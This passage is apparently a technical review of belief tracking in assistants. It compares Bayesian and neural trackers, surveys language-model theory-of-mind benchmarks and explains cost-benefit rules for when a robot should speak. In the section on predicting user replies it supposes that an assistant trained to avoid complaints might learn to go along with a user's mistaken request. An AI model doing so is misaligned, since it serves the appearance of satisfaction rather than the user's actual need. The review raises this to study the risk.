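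The result is strong evidence about transfer to new layouts, but it partly reflects what the designers supplied. They gave the Bayesian model a planner, a physics engine and the assumption that agents head for objects, while the network had to learn all this from 1,920 training trials. The network struggled even though, as *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) observes of AGENT, some of the differences between the training and test sets are relatively minor. Both models are now five years old, and a network with broader training might do much better. AGENT also leaves out false beliefs. Shu and colleagues chose abilities that children show before they can pass a false-belief test.

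### Knowledge tracing in tutoring systems

Bayesian and recurrent trackers have been compared for much longer in tutoring software. Knowledge tracing estimates whether a student has mastered a skill, such as adding fractions, from their answers so far. Unlike tracking beliefs about a scene, it doesn't represent what the student wrongly believes. A student who adds fractions by a wrong rule counts as not having mastered the skill, and the estimate doesn't include the rule.

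Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates from the mid-1990s, uses four numbers per skill: the chance that the student knows it at the start, the chance of learning it at each exercise, the chance of guessing right without it, and the chance of slipping up despite knowing it. Suppose the estimate of mastery is 0.4, with a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

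0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If the chance of learning is 0.2, the estimate then rises to 0.80. A wrong answer would instead have lowered it to 0.26.

Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces all this with a recurrent network that takes in each answer and predicts the next one. For 50 skills, it has about 250,000 adjustable weights, while the Bayesian version has 200 parameters. Piech and colleagues reported that the network reached an AUC of 0.86 on ASSISTments, a standard set of school mathematics exercises, compared with 0.67 for the Bayesian model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

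In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) investigated the source of this gap. About a third of it seems to have come from calculating the two scores differently. With the same calculation, the Bayesian model got 0.73. This model assumed that students never forget. Allowing for forgetting raised its score to 0.83, which closed about half of the original gap. Allowing for forgetting helps largely because recent answers are more informative than old ones. For example, a student who did badly on the last exercise because they were distracted may still be distracted.

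Khajah and colleagues also let the model estimate each student's general ability and group similar exercises into skills. Their results with all three extensions were:

| Data | Extended Bayesian model (AUC) | Recurrent network (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering course | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish exercises | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that the network did well because it was flexible enough to learn patterns that the original Bayesian model's assumptions ruled out. It learned them without anyone specifying them, whereas Khajah and colleagues had to identify what the Bayesian model lacked and fix each problem separately. Household trackers that keep old map entries indefinitely also assume that people don't forget, and a recurrent tracker with enough data might show where that assumption fails.

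The ranking from the 2016 result is out of date. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) credits transformer-style networks with the best recent benchmark results. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (2026) cites evidence that rankings also vary with the dataset, how researchers split and clean it, and how carefully they implement the older methods.

### The trade-offs

| | Bayesian tracker | Recurrent tracker |
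|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Little, because designers supply the structure | A lot, unless designers pick the inputs by hand |
| Time per step | Long if it must plan for every candidate belief | Short and fixed |
| New layouts | Works if the planner covers them | Often fails outside its training examples |
| New partners | Needs a correct model of how they choose | Needs varied partners in training |
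| Uncertainty | Explicit, but depends on the assumed model of the person | Explicit only for labelled targets |
| Inspection | Each number has a stated meaning | Reading h usually takes a second model |
| Person departs from the assumptions | Misreads the evidence until someone corrects the model | Copes if the training data include such behaviour |

Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2026) warn in *RegKT* that deep knowledge tracing tends to overfit small datasets, learning accidents of the examples along with the real patterns. ToMCAT had to learn only eight probabilities from its missions. Each is the chance that a player puts down a particular marker, given the player's own legend, the team's legend and whether the player has noticed a victim. The recurrent marker tracker could learn from just 12 missions because its designers had already reduced the players' behaviour to 12 counts.

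A network the size of the one used for knowledge tracing needs roughly 250,000 multiplications per step, which take a quarter of a millisecond on a processor that does a billion a second. The exact maze model took up to 20 seconds per action, and the sushi system took about 8 seconds per step, including choosing its message. The slow part is planning rather than Bayes' rule itself. ToMCAT can track three players live with 5,000 particles because it looks up the probability of each action in a learned table instead of planning.

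A tracker is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true 70% of the time. Explicit probabilities don't guarantee this. For example, one step toward cupboard B moved the robot's estimate to 0.25 or only to 0.45, depending on tau, and at most one of those estimates can be right. Soares and colleagues report that ToMCAT balances accuracy and coverage well at confidence levels up to 90%, but 12 missions are too few to check its calibration.

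The standard scores can miss the problem. AUC depends only on how a model ranks its predictions, so a model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores the same as one that gives them 0.3 and 0.2. According to *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (2026), knowledge tracing comparisons still mainly report AUC and accuracy. The size of the probability matters once software acts on it. Tutoring systems move a student on when estimated mastery passes a threshold, and *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) warns that models with similar predictive quality can lead to different decisions about who advances. The same problem would arise with a robot that speaks up when the estimated probability that a person holds a false belief exceeds 0.7.

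Soares and colleagues could follow ToMCAT's estimates through a mission. In one mission, player 1 marked a victim correctly under legend A. ToMCAT at first treated this as evidence that the whole team had adopted legend A, but wrongly leaned toward legend B for the player. Further markers corrected the mistake. A similar error in a recurrent network is much harder to trace. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes two problems in deep knowledge tracing: the model can fail to reproduce the answers it has just received, and its estimates of a student's knowledge are inconsistent between steps.

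ToMCAT's failures show how a Bayesian tracker goes wrong when people don't behave as it assumes. One player used marker 2 for rooms full of rubble. No victims were nearby, so the software inferred legend B, in which 2 means "no victim". Other players put down the wrong marker and replaced it at once, and the tracker counted both as evidence. Each error can be traced to a specific assumption, so a designer can fix it, for example by making the tracker ignore markers that a player replaces within a few seconds. A recurrent network might learn such exceptions, but only if they are common enough in its training data, and the data won't contain enough examples of a marker use that one player invents on the spot.

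### Letting a network do part of the work

Hybrid systems keep the explicit belief estimate and use a network for the slow or poorly understood parts of the calculation. Amortised inference does the heavy computation once, during training, so that later inferences are fast.

One option is to let the network propose candidate beliefs. A real kitchen has too many possible beliefs to check them all, but a network that has seen many people search for things can suggest a few likely ones. The tracker then weights each proposal by

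p(action | belief) × prior probability of the belief / probability that the network proposes it.

The division corrects for the network's bias. In the mug example, the three candidates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 start out equally likely. Suppose that after the step toward B, the network proposes them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, which overstates the first candidate. With tau at 4, the formula gives proposals of the three candidates weights of 0.40, 1.11 and 0.26, respectively. Multiplying the proposal rates by these weights and rescaling them to total 100% gives 64%, 33% and 3%, which matches the exact answer.

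A network can also replace the planner. It learns in advance how people with various beliefs act, then supplies p(action | belief) for each candidate belief almost immediately during the task. The weighting stays the same, but errors in the network's probabilities carry over into the belief estimate. Zhang and colleagues' model infers preferences in a similar way. A simulated robot learns by trial and error how to behave under different preferences, and the model favours the preferences whose simulated paths overlap most with the observed path.

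In tutoring, *StanBKT* (2026) describes BKTransformer, a 2025 system in which a neural network learns to set the parameters of the classical Bayesian model. In Hanabi, by contrast, Muglich and colleagues' neural network could do the belief tracking itself, filling in the hidden cards for a conventional search that tried out possible moves. Earlier work had used exact Bayesian updates to fill in the cards.

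As with particles, correcting the weights can't recover a belief the network never proposes. Drawing some proposals at random from the full list of locations reduces this risk. The software can also check the weights before rescaling them to add up to 1. If the observed action is very unlikely under every candidate, the right one is probably missing, and rescaling would hide this.

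## Language models as belief trackers

A hybrid tracker normally needs a network trained on the task at hand. A large language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, including many stories and conversations about people who are mistaken, so it can handle situations that no designer prepared it for. But it is much harder to find out how it produced an answer.

### Three ways to keep track

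Suppose a household robot's written log records that a person left the kitchen, the robot moved the person's mug from B to A, and the person came back to make coffee. The robot could give a language model the whole log and ask what to say next. Any tracking of the person's belief then happens inside the network, and the reply is the only clue to it. "Your mug is in A now" may mean that the model took the person's absence into account, but a model that announces every change would produce the same sentence. This implicit estimate of the person's belief is also lost when the session ends or the log grows too long for the model to read.

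The robot could instead have the model write down what the person thinks and revise the text as things happen. An entry might read, "The person thinks the mug is in B because they were next door when it was moved, and nobody has mentioned the move since." Text can record what a list of probabilities leaves out, such as the reason for a belief or the fact that a guest has never heard of the mug. But no fixed rule ensures that the model revises the entry by the right amount when the person steps toward B, and the word "probably" doesn't specify whether a planner should use 0.6 or 0.9.

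A language model can also propose candidate beliefs and estimate the probability of each action under each belief, while ordinary software does the Bayesian calculation.

### Written records

In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) pair a coding agent with a second language-model agent that keeps written records on each software developer. The records have three levels: full transcripts of past sessions, an analysis of each session, and an overall profile of the developer. The coding agent can query the second agent about what the developer probably wants, and the second agent updates the records after each session.

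The researchers tested this on 500 software problems, replacing the detailed descriptions with vague requests. GPT-5 simulated the developers, following 15 profiles based on real sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the agent solved 59.7% of the problems with the record and 18.1% without it. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) Searching the old transcripts directly helped less, and with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the share of solved problems from 18.7% to 14.4%. The division of labour may explain part of the gain, since a single agent that did both jobs solved 27% in a trial run of 100 problems.

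Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% after changes. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that the developers liked the suggestions but not that the suggestions improved their work.

ToM-SWE mostly records goals and preferences, such as which tools a developer likes. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) produces written "beliefs" from online shopping sessions, but these are also largely tastes and traits. Its software reconstructs which options were on the page, because a choice reveals little unless the alternatives are known. A language model then proposes several explanations for the choice, but there is no explicit likelihood for weighing them. Both systems show that keeping a written record is practical,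 but neither tests whether such a record can keep up with a person's false beliefs about the world.

One advantage of a written record is that the user can correct it. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, an agent that suggests contacts to students on an online master's programme and has served more than 11,000 of them. A student might write that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, and SAMI might record Seoul as their current location. When the student objects, the new design finds the processing step that caused the mistake, corrects the entry and explains what went wrong. The student's location is a fact rather than a belief, but the same procedure would let a person correct the robot's record of what they believe by telling it, "I saw you move it."

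### Hypotheses from a language model, arithmetic from Bayes

Ying and colleagues used a language model only to translate sentences about belief into formulas. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, give it almost everything except the arithmetic. In one of their examples, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. Does she believe the roses are fresh? AutoToM works as follows:

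1. The language model extracts what an observer can see: the roses are damaged, and Kavya is arranging them.
2. It proposes a minimal set of hidden variables. Here these are what Kavya has observed and what she believes.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the software drops the very unlikely ones.
4. It estimates the probabilities that link the variables, and the software combines them by Bayes' rule. The probability that Kavya believes the roses are fresh comes out at 0.50.
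5. The software scores this result as −(uncertainty) − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables). Uncertainty is the entropy of the answer, which is 0.693 for an even split and 0 for certainty. The score is −0.733, below the required −0.693.
6. The software therefore extends the model with Kavya's goal, a beautiful bouquet, and with her action. The probability rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so it stops. If extra variables hadn't helped, it would have gone back one step in time and tried again.

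The extended calculation is inverse planning:

weight of a belief ∝ Σ p(action | belief, goal) × p(belief | observation) × p(observation | state) × p(goal),

where Σ adds up the possible goals and observations. Going from 0.50 to 0.97 implies that the action is about 32 times as probable if Kavya thinks the roses are fresh. In the mug example, a designer would set this ratio through tau. Here it comes from whatever the language model has absorbed about how people behave, which saves a lot of work but isn't fitted to any particular person. The stopping rule is also lenient. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, a probability of about 0.67 is enough, and a robot deciding whether to interrupt someone may need to be surer than that.

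In the original tests, AutoToM raised GPT-4o's average score across five sets of theory-of-mind questions from 63% to 81%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now several generations old, so these figures don't show how much the method would improve a current model. AutoToM needed about 30 calls to the language model per question. On one set of easy questions about where an object really was, it scored 93%, compared with 100% for GPT-4o alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

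### Stating a belief and acting on it

According to *DialToM* (2026), Riemer and colleagues (2025) use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict what others will do and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. A robot with only the first might answer "They think it's in B" when asked, but say nothing as the person walks to B. Most tests for language models have measured only literal theory of mind.

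In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same tasks. Teams of language-model agents moved objects around a simulated house. Each agent had private information, could enter only certain rooms and could send only a few messages. Afterwards, the researchers asked the agents about one another's knowledge, for example what state another agent thought the fridge was in. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so failures should reflect missing information rather than an inability to carry out the task.

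On the hard half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they answered 45% of the belief questions on average. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because three successes in a row are much harder than one. The table shows success rates per attempt for four of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions, hard |
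|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The gap on the hard tasks is still large, partly because of how the researchers built the set. An automated agent wrote the tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that current models had failed. On the standard set, where 80% of the examples were such tasks, the two Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly. So a model doesn't always need to be able to report a partner's belief to act well. An agent that shares all the information it can may succeed without tracking who knows what.

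Language models are also still unreliable at reporting a partner's beliefs. *ToMAS* (2026) cites results in which models score above 80% on questions about a shared environment but below 40% on questions about what a partner knows.

An agent can also act on an estimate too late. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied this in cooking games, where a language-model planner picks a job that takes many steps and often continues it after a teammate has switched jobs. Their system, BayesBeliefAgent, adds a small Bayesian tracker that uses inverse planning to infer the teammate's current skill, meaning the job they are doing, from their actions. Despite the system's name, it does not track what the teammate believes.

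Before each update, the tracker checks how probable the teammate's latest actions were under its best guess so far. If they were very improbable, and the guess had been stable and held with high confidence, the tracker interrupts the current job and prompts the language model for a new plan. The check has to come first because the update may shift the estimate to a skill that explains the new actions.

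The tracker reduced the belief-action gap, which is the share of decisions where the agent had identified the teammate's skill correctly but took an action that didn't complement it. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could achieve a similar reward, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game. A household robot could apply the same check to its estimate of what a person believes, and reconsider staying silent when the person does something very unlikely under that estimate.

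### Requests based on a mistake

The tests most relevant to an assistant are those where the user asks for the wrong thing because of a false belief. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first titled *Beyond Words*, collects 390 such scenarios. In a typical one, a programmer sees an error message about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling the package as asked would not fix the error.

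The researchers compared two prompts. One simply asked for help. The other asked the model to work out the user's belief and relevant background, and then to use both in its solution. A language model scored the solutions from 0 to 100 against a checklist for each scenario. The table gives averages over the four subject areas, which were programming, education, culture and personal preferences:

| Model | Asked for help only | Asked to infer the belief first | The same, after ten turns of conversation |
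|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Asking about the belief helped every model on average. The extra reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause, since an ordinary instruction to think step by step brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B only to 20.7. Giving the models the correct belief and background generally improved their solutions. Another user's belief and background made the solutions worse on average for every model tested.

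However, the user is mistaken in every scenario, so a prompt that draws attention to the user's beliefs also hints that something is wrong with them. The benchmark also can't test whether a suspicious assistant would annoy well-informed users. Ruan and colleagues judged 47% of instructions in real coding sessions to be incomplete or incorrect, so such suspicion would be misplaced for about half of them. The agents noticed and adapted to only 19% of the flawed instructions.

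The conversation made a bigger difference than the prompt. Ten turns added 14 to 31 points for the four best models. The researchers didn't test the plain request with a conversation, so it isn't clear whether asking for the belief still helps once the model has ten turns of evidence.

Training can also improve this ability. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with rewards for inferring the user's belief and background and for solving the problem. Its average solution score after ten turns rose from 31.6 to 41.1.

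### Predicting the reply instead of the belief

An assistant can also learn to anticipate what the user will say, without ever describing what they think. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen3-8B to do this in October 2026. The assistant can ask a question, submit a final answer or start a hidden loop:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It predicts the user's reply to the draft.
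3. A fixed set of word-based rules classifies the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied.
4. If the predicted reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times, before showing it.

During training, another language model plays the user and replies to every draft, including those the assistant discarded. The assistant learns to predict these replies by reducing −log p(actual reply | conversation and draft), averaged over the length of the reply. It also receives a reward for success at the task, minus a small penalty for taking up the user's time.

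| Training | Maths problems solved | Program tests passed | Overlap with the reference text in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with no hidden loop | 74.1% | 48.9% | 17.9 |
| Hidden loop, but no training on replies | 77.8% | 47.0% | 18.0 |
| Hidden loop and training on replies | 79.6% | 51.1% | 19.1 |

In maths, about two thirds of the improvement came with the hidden loop and the rest with training on replies. In coding and writing, the loop alone brought no clear gain, and the improvement came with training on replies. The effect of this training is uncertain in maths and coding, where the standard errors are about 1.7 and 3 points respectively. The training also reduced the number of replies the user had to write, by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

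Predicting a user's reply is a poor substitute for tracking their beliefs when the user is wrong. Zeng and colleagues' simulated users had reference information about the task, so their complaints were usually worth acting on. The programmer with the missing package would complain if the agent refused to reinstall it, and an assistant trained to avoid complaints might learn to go along with the mistake. The reward for success counteracts this only if success is defined by what the user needs rather than what they asked for. No one has yet tried the method with real people.

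### Belief representations inside the network

Researchers look for beliefs inside a language model by probing, the method that Mon-Williams and colleagues used on their soup-making agent. Here, the classifier predicts a story character's belief from the model's internal activity. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such probes show that language models contain representations of these beliefs.

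A probe can show that a model contains information about a person's beliefs, but not that the model uses this information to choose its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible reasons why a model might state a belief correctly and then fail to act on it. The model may lack the ability to track beliefs and get its correct answers from something shallower. It may have the ability but not apply it unless prompted. Or it may represent the belief without connecting it to the process that selects its actions. Better results with suitable prompts, like those in BASIS, favour the second explanation. To test the third, researchers would have to change the representation directly and check whether the model's actions change.

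The second explanation also fits a known weakness. Models sometimes attribute a false belief to a character who knows the truth when the story resembles the false-belief test. In the kitchen, such a model might assume that the person, having left the room, expects the mug to be in B, even though the log shows that they watched the move through a glass door. The robot would then correct the person unnecessarily.

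### Do explicit records still help?

If a strong model already represents what people believe, it may not need an explicit record. The best evidence for this view comes from *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested two prompting methods and two training methods on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. These methods raise scores on story-based theory-of-mind tests, but none significantly improved the models' work with simulated users on maths, physics, coding or document editing. GPT-4o's score on the question-answering tasks rose from 83.2% to 83.4% at best. The methods raised the scores of GPT-4o's emotional-support replies, but 100 people who chatted with the different versions showed no reliable preference.

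In BASIS, which tested much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most from explicit inference of all six models. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is a strong model, this suggests that explicit inference does not matter less for stronger models. However, Ruan and colleagues did not test the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Someone who wants help with an equation usually has no false belief about the world that changes what the assistant should do, whereas every user in BASIS has one. Explicit inference probably helps when the user is mistaken and does little otherwise. A household robot meets both kinds of people without knowing which is which, but neither study compares mistaken and well-informed users under the same conditions.

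A written record of what the person believes is useful however strong the model is, because it survives from one session to the next and the person can read and correct it. But a model can write "thinks the mug is in B" and then reply without using the note. A numerical estimate avoids this problem if separate software uses it to calculate whether speaking is worthwhile.

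## Choosing messages by their effect on the task

A message is worth sending if it improves what the person does enough to outweigh the burden of listening. To work out the improvement, the robot has to predict what the person will do with and without the message. Both predictions depend on what the person believes, so this is where the belief estimate starts to affect the robot's behaviour.

### From message to outcome

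Written out, Buehler and Weisswange's optimisation criterion of the person's reward minus a cost for each message is the

expected sum over the remaining steps of [R(s, a, s′) − c(s, m)],

where R is the reward when the person's action a changes the state of the world from s to s′, and c is the cost of message m in state s. Silence costs nothing.

A message appears directly only in the cost term. It can raise the reward only by changing what the person does, so the machine plans over a state that includes the human belief as well as the world. Every step of the plan goes through the same chain:

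1. The message gives the person an extra observation, which changes their belief by Bayes' rule.
2. The person chooses an action by softmax choice, using the changed belief.
3. The action changes the world and earns a reward.
4. The person observes the result and updates their belief again, which sets the starting point for the next step.

Multiplying the probabilities along this chain gives the probability of each outcome. The machine has only an estimate of the human's belief, so it averages the result over that estimate. Exact planning is feasible only for small problems, so Buehler and Weisswange look two steps ahead and estimate the rest as if the state of the world were fully known.

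### When to mention the mug

In the mug example, the chain can be a single step. The mug is in cupboard A, opening the right cupboard first is worth 1, and tau is 4. Before the person moves, the three candidate beliefs are equally likely, and the chance that the person opens A is 0.50. If the robot says where the mug is, the chance rises to 0.98. The message therefore gains 0.48, which is less than the 0.6 penalty for sending it, so the robot stays silent.

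Then the person takes a step toward B. With the updated belief estimate, the chance that they will open A is only 0.22, but a message would still raise it to 0.98. The gain is now about 0.765, so the robot speaks. Its decision changed because its estimate of what the person believes changed, while the mug stayed in the same place.

Waiting has a further advantage, because half the time the person will step toward A and probably won't need the message. The table gives the average value of three simple rules, after subtracting the cost of any message:

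| Rule | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.4 | Cost 0.6 | Cost 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speak | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Speak at once | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Speak only after a step toward B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

If speaking has a penalty of 0.4, a robot that compares only speaking now with never speaking would speak at once, since the gain of 0.48 exceeds the penalty. A robot that plans one step further would wait, assuming that turning round has no penalty. If the penalty to the person for a wasted step is more than about 0.2, speaking at once is better.

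The penalty for sending a message also determines whether tracking the belief is useful. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), a paper on communication between language models, proves that information about a receiver has no decision value if the same message is best whatever the information turns out to be. In the kitchen example, telling someone who already gives A a probability of 0.9 gains only 0.02, while telling someone who gives it 0.1 gains 0.94. The robot should always speak if the penalty is below 0.02 and never speak if it is above 0.94, so the person's belief affects the decision only when the penalty is between those values.

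Other parts of the user model can also reverse the decision. Suppose the person was equally likely to want the mug or a plate, and the plates are in B. After the step toward B, the chance that they want the mug is only 34%. The message doesn't help someone fetching a plate, so its gain shrinks to 0.26 and the robot should stay silent. If the person is making coffee, and so was 95% likely to want the mug before the step, the gain is 0.69 and the robot should speak.

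A low tau also makes the robot more likely to stay silent. At a tau of 0.5, the gain after the step toward B is only 0.14, because the robot expects the person to open the wrong cupboard fairly often even when they know where the mug is. A robot that underestimates how reliably people act on what they know will therefore underestimate the benefit of telling them anything.

The calculation also assumes that the person believes the message. If they ignore some messages, the gain shrinks in proportion, and at a cost of 0.6 they would have to accept at least 78% of them for the message after the step to be worthwhile. *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether people accept a robot's corrections. Designers will therefore usually have to guess the acceptance rate.

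### The closed door

Buehler and Weisswange's example uses the 352-state maze from their demonstration of belief inference, with two possible goals and a door that may be closed. Each move carries a penalty of 1 for the simulated person. A second agent, the speaker, can see everything except the person's belief. At each step it can reveal one thing, with a penalty of 1.5: the state of the door, the location of the goal, or where the person is and which way they are facing. A message therefore has to save at least two moves to be worthwhile.

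In the first scenario, the person knows the map and is right about the goal, but is unsure which of three places she is standing in. She also wrongly thinks the door on the short route is open. She turns right and sees walls that narrow down where she is, then turns right again, toward the short route. The speaker infers from this second turn that she is probably right about the goal and wrong about the door. It predicts that, without a message, she would walk to the closed door and have to come back, so it tells her about the door, and she takes the longer, open route.

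A simpler system could have noticed that she had left the best route and warned her, but she wouldn't have known from the warning whether she was wrong about the door or the goal. Proposing the next move would also have left her unaware of what was wrong. Telling her all three facts would have solved the problem, but with a penalty of 4.5 instead of 1.5.

In the second scenario, the person starts on the same square but faces west. She doesn't know that the door is closed, and her next step again takes her off the best route. This time the speaker stays silent, because she will see that the door is closed once she takes that step. A rule that corrects every false belief or responds to every detour would interrupt her unnecessarily.

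The speaker can also send a message while the person is still on the best route, because even a small probability that a false belief will lead to a very bad outcome can be reason enough to speak. The speaker tolerates ordinary slips, since the softmax choice model allows for people who know the facts and still take a wrong turn. Some true messages would make the person's route worse, and the speaker withholds them.

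### Making sushi with people

Buehler and colleagues tested the approach with people in their 2021 sushi study. Fourteen participants carried out 8,515 actions and made 587 errors, a rate of about 7%. Of these errors, 481, or about four in five, were related to what the participant believed, so the right information might have prevented them. This is a much stronger case for belief tracking than results from any simulated maze.

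Assistance had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.014; if assistance did nothing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 70 studies). Bühler reports that participants who received messages became aware much sooner of important things they had missed. The robot gave them facts and left the decisions to them.

The study's main limitation is that a human expert triggered the messages, because the software was too slow to keep up with people. When the researchers later ran the software on the recorded data, it matched 74% of the expert's choices. The study therefore shows that well-chosen messages help people with false beliefs. It is weaker evidence that this software can choose them, because the study didn't test how participants would respond when the software's choices differed from the expert's.

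The researchers also compared the approach with established communication strategies. According to Bühler, weighing benefits against costs helped people efficiently without interrupting them unnecessarily. This fits the mug table, where a fixed rule does well at some costs and badly at others. At a cost of 0.4 or 0.6, however, the full calculation gives the same result as the rule of speaking only after a step toward B. A designer who knows the task and the cost of interrupting may be able to write a simple rule that works nearly as well and is fast enough to use live.

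### Scoring the change of plan

Another way to save time is to stop the chain before the outcome and look only at how much a message would change the person's plan. This requires a measure of the difference between two plans, each of which is a set of probabilities over actions. The usual choice is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a)),

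where Σ adds up the actions a. It is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as P gives high probability to actions that Q considers unlikely. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q generally changes the result. If P gives some probability to an action that Q rules out completely, the divergence is infinite.

GOMA, the household system in which Ying and colleagues track beliefs with particles, scores the sharing of a fact as

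KL(person's expected plan with the fact ‖ person's expected plan without it) − C,

where C is the communication cost. Silence scores zero, and the robot picks the option with the highest score. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The robot lists the facts it is fairly sure of, such as the location of a plate.
2. For each sampled belief and goal, it plans what the person would do now.
3. It adds one fact at a time to the sampled belief and plans again.
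4. It averages the plans over the samples and calculates the score for each fact.

The robot can also ask for information, and it scores a question by how much the answer would change its own plan.

For the mug, the divergence is 0.60 before the person moves and 1.42 after the step toward B. With C set to 1, GOMA would therefore stay silent before the step and speak after it, the same choices the reward calculation gives. C has to be set separately, though, because it is on a different scale from the reward.

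Ying and colleagues introduced the score because an utterance's effect on the whole task is hard to estimate directly. They call it a proxy reward, meaning a stand-in for that effect.

### How GOMA performed

In the cooking game Overcooked, GOMA worked with a simulated person in another room. Neither could see what the other was doing, and hot food cooled if the rest of the dish wasn't ready. The pair finished in 46.8 steps on average, 44.6% faster than the simulated person alone. In the household simulator VirtualHome, the pair looked for objects such as plates and forks and needed 20.1 steps, a speedup of 55.8%.

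These speedups overstate what communication contributes because they are measured against one agent working alone, and an assistant also does physical work. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) recommends judging a robot against what the person would have done without it. That is a sensible way to judge the robot as a whole, but judging its messages requires a comparison with the same robot staying silent. Ying and colleagues included this comparison, and GOMA did better than the silent assistant in both settings.

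The Overcooked results also include a simple rule. One version of the assistant reported every completed part of the recipe and regularly asked about the person's progress. The researchers added up the steps, the messages and a penalty for cold food, so lower is better:

| Assistant in Overcooked | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| GOMA | 58.1 |
| Silent | 65.1 |
| Regular updates and questions | 72.0 |

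Talking by a fixed schedule was worse than saying nothing. GOMA's total leaves room for only about 3.5 messages per game.

Ying and colleagues also had 12 people use the VirtualHome version, each completing five tasks with a different assistant every time. GOMA again gave the largest speedup, and participants rated it higher on all four questions, including whether it was helpful and whether it understood their goal. CoELA, an assistant based on a language model, inferred goals by the same method, but participants didn't think it understood theirs. It mostly reported its own progress, whereas GOMA mentioned things participants were looking for.

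One assistant shared random facts about objects the person didn't know about. With a simulated partner, it did slightly better than a silent assistant because it occasionally mentioned something useful. In a small test with twelve real people in a simulator, the advantage disappeared because they stopped paying attention to it. Testing with a simulated person who reads every message therefore makes talkative assistants look better than they are.

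### Large changes that help nobody

KL divergence measures how much a plan changes, not whether it improves. Suppose the person wants a plate and knows there are plates in B, but not that there are also plates in A. With tau at 4, they will open B with probability 0.98. If the robot mentions the plates in A, the person becomes equally likely to open either cupboard. The divergence is 1.33, almost as high as for the mug after the step toward B, so with C at 1 the robot would speak. But the person would have found a plate anyway, so the message doesn't help them.

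The score also doesn't account for what is at stake. If a message about a hot pan and a message about a misplaced spoon shift the person's plan by the same amount, GOMA gives them the same score. Scoring messages by reward can distinguish them if the designer has assigned a large enough penalty to a burn.

*Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a related proxy in teams of language models. It scores a message by running the receiving model with and without it and comparing how close the two results come to the right answer. Messages scored high both where communication helped and where it did harm. The proxy measures only a message's benefit, and judging its overall usefulness also requires accounting for a downside of communicating that the paper calls the protocol tax. This is only an indirect test of GOMA, because the measure is coarser than GOMA's and the receivers aren't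 people.

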